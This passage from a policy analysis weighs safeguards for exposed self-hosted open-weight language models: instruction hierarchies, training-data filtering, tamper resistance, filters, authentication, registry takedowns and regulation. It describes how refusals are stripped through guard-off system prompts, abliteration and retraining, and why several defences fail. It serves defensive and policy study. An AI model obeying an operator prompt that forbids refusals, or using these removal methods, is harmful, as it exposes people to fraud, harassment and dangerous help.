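A hypothetical example shows how much inherited or copied prompts can matter. Suppose operators with criminal aims run 500 of 10,000 hosts (5%), and a guard-off prompt appears on 20% of their hosts and 2% of the other 9,500. Then 100 of their hosts and 190 others have the prompt, so a host with the prompt has a 34% chance (100/290) of belonging to an operator with criminal aims.

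Now suppose a popular package includes the prompt by default, which raises the share among the other operators from 2% to 6%. The prompt is then on 570 of their hosts, and the probability that a host with the prompt belongs to a criminal falls to 100/670, or 15%. Criminals use the prompt as often as before, but it is weaker evidence of criminal intent because more people have it for other reasons.

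In general, if p is the share of operators with criminal aims, a the share of their hosts with the prompt, and b the share of other hosts with it, the probability is

p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

The starting share p matters as much as the prompt. The table still uses invented numbers, keeping a at 20% and varying the other two.

| Operators with criminal aims | Prompt on 2% of other hosts | Prompt on 6% of other hosts |
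|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 34% | 15% |
| 20% | 71% | 45% |

Researchers cannot tell from the SentinelLABS count which cell is closest to the truth. In the first example, 2.9% of all hosts have the prompt, far more than the 0.11% in the scan. But if the rates among criminals and everyone else were both 25 times lower, at 0.8% and 0.08%, about 0.12% of hosts would have it, and the probability that a host with the prompt belongs to a criminal would still be 34%. Lower rates could also fit the scan and give the 15% result. Researchers would need to know how much more common the prompt is among criminals than among everyone else, and no scan has measured that.

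A second piece of evidence can change the estimate far more than the prompt does. In the example with inherited defaults, criminals run 100 of the 670 hosts with the prompt. If advertisements on crime forums lead to 20 of those 100 hosts and, through mistakes or false claims, to six of the other 570, an advertised host has a 77% chance of belonging to a criminal operator. For a host without an advertisement, the chance falls only from 15% to 12%, because most of the criminals in this example do not advertise.

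## What the findings mean for safeguards

An uncensored system prompt is weak evidence of its operator's purpose, so safeguards that rely on it to judge people will often be wrong. Most existing safeguards instead act on the model, on the software that runs it, or through the companies that distribute and host it. An operator with a private machine chooses the weights, the software and every instruction the model receives. A safeguard restrains that operator only if the developer built it into the weights and it is hard to remove, or if someone else can enforce it.

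After releasing an open-weight model, a developer usually can't add protections or revoke access. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the gpt-oss models, and that OpenAI would then be unable to do either.

### Refusals and the ranking of instructions

Trained refusals are the main protection inside most open-weight models. In the persona experiments, a system prompt removed most of one model's refusals but few of another's. Abliteration usually removes more. Some developers now also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a user cannot overrule the system prompt.

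Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Let C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ be the sets of responses that satisfy the system message, the developer's message, the user's message and the output of any tools. The model should work down the list, and at each step

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they have none

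Suppose the system message forbids help with weapons and the user asks for some. No response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request. Now suppose an operator writes a system message that forbids refusals. B₁ then contains only answers that comply, and the user's request is compatible with them, so the rule selects the harmful answer. Safety training does not appear in the formula because it is not a message. The model may still refuse, but that would break the ranking.

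Guo and colleagues assume that the model's provider writes the system prompt, which is true of ChatGPT but not of a downloaded model. They trained GPT-5-Mini, a closed model, to follow the system prompt over lower-ranked messages, using messages that a second model wrote to trick it. Its average score on 16 tests of whether it follows this ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt included a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training helps careful operators guard against hostile users, but it offers no protection if the operator is hostile.

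The ranking doesn't help much against intruders either, because a stranger who reaches an unprotected server can send the top-ranked message. The ranking works best when an application or hosting company stands between the model and the people using it.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritise system messages over developer messages because companies hosting the models might let customers add their own developer messages, which could get around the guardrails. A host that reserves the system message for its own policy can therefore limit the effect of a customer's prompt to turn off the guardrails. This limit may not always hold, because both gpt-oss models generally scored below OpenAI's closed o4-mini on tests of whether models follow this order of priority. Even in GPT-5-Mini, the new training left the score for conflicts between system and developer messages unchanged at 86%.

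*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level ranking of instructions that puts a platform's fixed safety policy above the application developer's system prompt. On a private machine, the operator controls all five levels and can leave the safety policy out.

Developers could instead train the model to keep some refusals whatever the system message says, by including prompts that tell it to drop its safeguards among the training examples. That would probably make stock prompts less effective, though abliteration would still work. It would also make the model less useful to operators with good reasons to lift refusals, such as the criminal court whose staff needed help with violent case files. Limiting these fixed refusals to a short list of the most harmful requests would hinder lawful users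 less than training the model to resist permissive instructions in general.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

No prompt can extract knowledge that the weights do not contain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

They used a language model to list key terms from a collection of such texts, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed flagged documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

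The filtered models did about as well as guessing on one set of questions about biological threats, and their general knowledge did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models largely resisted this training, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Another defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

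These models had no trained refusals, so the experiment did not test abliteration or a guard-off prompt. Neither would probably work on a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, because both reduce refusals without adding knowledge.

An operator can get around the filter by supplying the information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions on the topic well. A search tool would have the same effect, and nearly half of the exposed hosts in the SentinelLABS scan advertised tool calling. Circuit breaking blocked answers from a supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out, however, that someone who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without the model.

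The filter is also the wrong kind of defence against many of the harms that researchers associate with exposed servers. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model learns from a small set of documents, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering has not reliably suppressed propensities. The harms that Carrier Management lists include scams, harassment and hate speech. These mostly require fluent writing, and a model trained without virology papers can still write a convincing letter that claims to be from a bank.

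How long the protection lasts depends on the attacker's resources. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot of training. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the makers of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test sets they drew on reported spending more than $200,000.

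In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering last longer. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then retrained each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters.

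| Defence | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing medical knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medical knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 times |

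The advantage was about three times in the smallest model and grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the text of 17 books, or 0.01% of the model's training data, and an attacker could collect that much medical text in an afternoon.

These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed before it could predict medical prose, which it may learn to do by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specialised facts. "Tamper-resistant" can therefore have very different meanings. Neither experiment covers models as large or capable as the best open-weight ones.

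Filtering hurts people who need the knowledge it removes. A hospital would have little use for a model trained to be bad at medicine, and Glarou and Jaggi's models also lost some ability in biology, the closest related subject they wanted to keep. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, since a developer could restore the removed material fairly efficiently, while doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. Vetted laboratories might then get a fuller version of the model. The paper describes filtering as the safer option for now because safeguards added after the main training are not yet robust.

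### Resistance to tampering

Other defences leave the knowledge in place and try to make refusals hard to remove. They performed badly in the broadest test so far, *TamperBench*, in which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Five of the models had extra defences. The researchers searched for the most effective settings for each model and attack. To exclude models that complied with every request but could no longer answer competently, they counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge.

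Replies to harmful requests were graded from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that were compliant, specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on them. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, so few people would choose to run it. Preliminary attacks on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters worked about as well as those on the small models.

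Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. One, Booster, reduced the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 when they limited the attacker to a short training run with little harmful data, but it failed against the full attack. Such a defence might delay a casual user, but it would not stop a producer who publishes altered models for others to download. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that abliteration also weakens defences designed against retraining, and that a countermeasure restores part of the lost protection.

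Even retraining on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore make it refuse less often without knowing. This is another reason not to infer intent from a server's behaviour.

Tamper resistance does little about guard-off prompts, because an operator whose prompt already works has no reason to modify the weights. It could also harm legitimate users if it also blocked harmless modifications. Adapting a model to a new language or profession is one of the main reasons to want open weights, so a defence has to stop attacks without preventing that kind of adaptation.

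### Filters beside the model

A separate filter reads the user's request, the model's reply or both, and blocks what a policy forbids. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two open-weight models built to label content according to a written policy. Meta points developers to its Llama Protection tools.

Neither a guard-off prompt nor abliteration affects a well-separated filter, because both act only on the main model. But the operator decides whether to install a filter and writes its policy, and an operator who has told the main model to ignore its safety rules is unlikely to add a second model that enforces them.

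Filters are therefore most useful when someone other than the prompt's author controls them. A university could put one in front of a model that students configure, and a hosting company could do the same for models its customers configure. OpenAI says developers and businesses will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections on its own services.

Registries could filter system prompts without reading anyone's conversations. Ollama's library already displays the system prompt stored in a package, so a classifier could check that text when a user uploads the package. The classifier would catch blunt commands more easily than a character description that lowers refusals without mentioning rules. It might also flag harmless packages, including one whose prompt merely calls the assistant uncensored. A warning label would suit uncertain cases better than removal.

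Filters that read conversations have greater drawbacks. Many people run their own models so that no company sees their medical questions or unpublished novels, and a filter run by an outside company would remove that privacy. A filter on the same machine would keep conversations private, but the operator could switch it off.

### Passwords, defaults and what researchers would lose

Ollama could require a password or key by default whenever its interface accepts outside connections. This would stop strangers from using the owner's hardware, sending their own system prompts or planting altered models. It would not restrain the operator, who has the password and can share it with customers.

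It would also prevent the kind of scan that found the 201 hosts. SentinelLABS still recommends that defenders give these servers the same authentication, monitoring and network controls as other systems exposed to the internet.

Researchers would have to be careful with scans made after such a change. Suppose 90% of hosts began to require a password. If operators with guard-off prompts did so at the same rate as everyone else, the count would fall from 201 to about 20 without anyone deleting a prompt. If 95% of those operators required a password, about 10 would remain visible among 17,500 open hosts. The measured rate would fall from 0.11% to 0.06%, and someone might wrongly credit the new default with halving the use of such prompts.

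Closing the servers is still the better choice. It would protect owners of all kinds from intruders, whereas leaving the servers open has so far produced only one rough public count of prompts that turn off safeguards. Researchers could still use decoy servers, which do not depend on other people's mistakes, and study public repositories. They could also run one careful scan shortly before a new default takes effect, as a baseline. A server that requires a password may still identify its software, so researchers might still be able to count hosts without reading their contents.

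Some owners would find a password inconvenient, especially on a home network where several programs share a model. But a password would not restrict what they ask the model, so wanting to protect lawful unrestricted use is little reason to oppose one.

### Takedowns at registries

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to Stokel-Walker, in early October 2026 the company removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. In November the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other producers' models marketed for offensive security also remained, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one.

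The policy depends on what a model is designed for, and an abliterated model may have no particular purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that his program, Heretic, "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, said he felt torn.

If enforcement depends on a model's label, publishers can comply by deleting a few words from the name. The weights would be as dangerous as before, and researchers would lose one of the few signs of intended use. Requiring users to accept conditions leaves the label in place and adds a small barrier, although people can lie about their purpose.

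Uneven moderation extends beyond text models and cyber attacks. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tested nine top image tools on the site and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. The harmful act is much easier to define in those cases than it is for a general-purpose language model.

Taking down an original model has limited effect because its repackaged copies remain available under other accounts and sometimes on other registries. Three accounts make about half of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs calls this layer the narrowest point in the supply.

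One of those accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs does not say whether the site or the owner removed the account. It says copies persist elsewhere but does not report how many of the 936 models had another compressed copy. That number would show whether action against large redistributors works better than action against producers.

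Even if removing an account worked at first, others could take over. Compressing a model is largely automatic, and users would send their requests to any account that still accepted them. Removing an account can also destroy a lot of ordinary work. Deleting RichardErkhov's account, for example, would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best case for takedowns. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different. His argument holds for people who give up easily, but it has become weaker since Heretic reduced removing safeguards to one command. Takedowns also do not remove the guard-off prompts that people copy from tutorials.

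Security testers, novelists and companies that sell lawful adult services get models from the same registries as people who intend harm. 10a Labs observes that changes to the copying layer would affect commercial and hobbyist users regardless of intent. A registry would hurt fewer lawful users if it acted on evidence of harmful design and published its reasons than if it banned the word "uncensored".

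### Notices to hosting providers

A security team that finds a dangerous server normally sends an abuse notice to the company responsible for its network. SentinelLABS explains that a cloud company can switch off a machine or cancel its credentials. If the server is in someone's home, there may be nobody with both the power and the legal authority to act.

If the 201 hosts were distributed like the rest of the scan, about 64 would be with large cloud companies and about 64 on telecom or residential networks. SentinelLABS does not report their actual distribution.

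SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous because its scan could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts. That is probably an overstatement. A missing label means that the researchers did not know what type of organization the network belonged to, such as a cloud company or a university. The network may still have a registered owner and an address for complaints. Identifying the customer using the network is harder, particularly when home IP addresses change. The notice must give the exact time of the observation, and the provider's records must go back far enough.

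Many hosts that appeared only once in the scan would be gone before anyone read a notice, so persistent hosts are better targets for notices.

Providers can act on an open port with more confidence than on an uncensored system prompt, because the port is easy to verify and most owners would want to know about it. The prompt may belong to a novelist or a licensed security tester, and it may break neither the law nor the provider's terms. Shutting down every server with such a prompt would also lead operators to send their prompts with each request, where no scanner would find them.

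### What developers accept responsibility for

Several of the companies involved stated their positions in response to the 2026 scan. A Meta spokesperson declined to discuss developers' responsibility for later abuse or how people might report concerns, but mentioned the company's Llama Protection tools and guide to responsible use, both of which depend on the operator's cooperation.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI Red Team, gave a fuller answer. His team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. He said Microsoft evaluates models before release, including for use on exposed, self-hosted and tool-calling servers, and monitors for new kinds of misuse afterwards. Those are the right conditions to test, but he gave no results. Ollama did not respond, and Google and Anthropic did not answer the questions.

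Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, said that responsibility is shared once a model is public. She does not blame laboratories for every misuse, but thinks they have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm, document risks and supply tools and guidance. Guard-off prompts have circulated openly since at least 2023, so they surely count as foreseeable. A developer that takes this duty seriously could keep publishing weights and also report refusal rates under a set of hostile system prompts, along with the usual rates under a neutral one.

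### Testing before release

Some counterterrorism specialists want developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards could be removed and the model was capable enough to be dangerous, the developer would restrict or cancel the release. The specialists would also place duties on registries and hosting services, including checks on customers who run altered models at scale.

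All 21 models in *TamperBench* failed, so the result of the first half of that test is predictable. A ban on releasing models with removable safeguards would currently stop nearly every open-weight release, including models too weak to do much damage. It is more useful to ask what a model can do after its safeguards are removed.

OpenAI asked a similar question before it released gpt-oss. It retrained the larger model to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, and concluded that the retrained model still fell short of its threshold for high capability. GLM-5.3, from another developer, may need more caution. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests it exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set once its restrictions were removed.

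Developers' safeguard tests need independent checks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers reported that their defences survived thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers broke the best ones within several hundred. Developers who test their own releases have the same incentive to stop attacking early.

Duties on hosting services would reach operators who rent hardware or sell access to altered models, but not models run on home machines. Tests before release cannot reach those operators. The duties could also expose lawful customers to intrusive questions, so it makes sense to limit them to services above a certain size.

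### What current law covers

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, but it exempts those who publish weights under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

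People who remove refusals come nowhere near that. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so

original training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. Retraining the model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Abliteration can take even less. A guard-off prompt uses no training at all.

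The computing threshold spares thousands of people who adapt models to a language or a hobby from paperwork meant for large companies. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger, because abliteration, the most worrying change, is also one of those that need the least. A rule based on the effect of a change would cover abliteration, but it would also cover a court that retrained a model to discuss violent crime.

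The operator of a server may still have duties as a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Many of a deployer's duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as retraining, taking into account how they release the model. Nobody has yet demonstrated a refusal-based safeguard that meets this standard in an open-weight model.

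US rules concentrate on the most advanced models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with less than a hundredth of that, and exposed hosts typically run models of about this size. A strict review of frontier models could still matter later, as smaller models with similar abilities replace today's large ones.

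Fraud, threats and the sexual abuse of children are crimes regardless of which model or system prompt someone uses. Criminal law can therefore be enforced without inferring intent from the system prompt's wording, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

### Controls and the threats they address

| Control | Operator's guard-off prompt | Altered weights | Intruders on an exposed host |
|---|---|---|---|
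| Refusal training | Works on some models and requests | Mostly fails | May refuse, unless the intruder sends a guard-off prompt or installs another model |
| Ranking instructions by source | Fails if the operator writes the top message, but can limit a hosting service's customers | Easily lost | Fails if the intruder can send a system message |
| Filtering training data | Withholds specialised knowledge unless someone supplies it | Withholds it until someone retrains the model with enough good data | Withholds it unless the intruder supplies it or installs another model |
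| Tamper resistance | Not designed for this | Delays weak attacks and fails against strong ones | No effect on ordinary requests |
| Separate filter | Works if someone else controls it | Works if someone else controls it | Works if every request passes through it |
| Authentication by default | No effect | No effect | Keeps out most strangers |
| Registry takedowns | Remove packaged prompts but not copied text | Make models harder to find, though copies remain | Little effect |
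| Notices to hosting providers | Possible at cloud companies, with a risk of shutting down lawful users | The same, if anyone can tell that the weights are altered | Can get open servers closed |
| Tamper testing before release | Could include hostile system prompts | Shows what the model can do without safeguards, while the developer can still withhold it | No direct effect |
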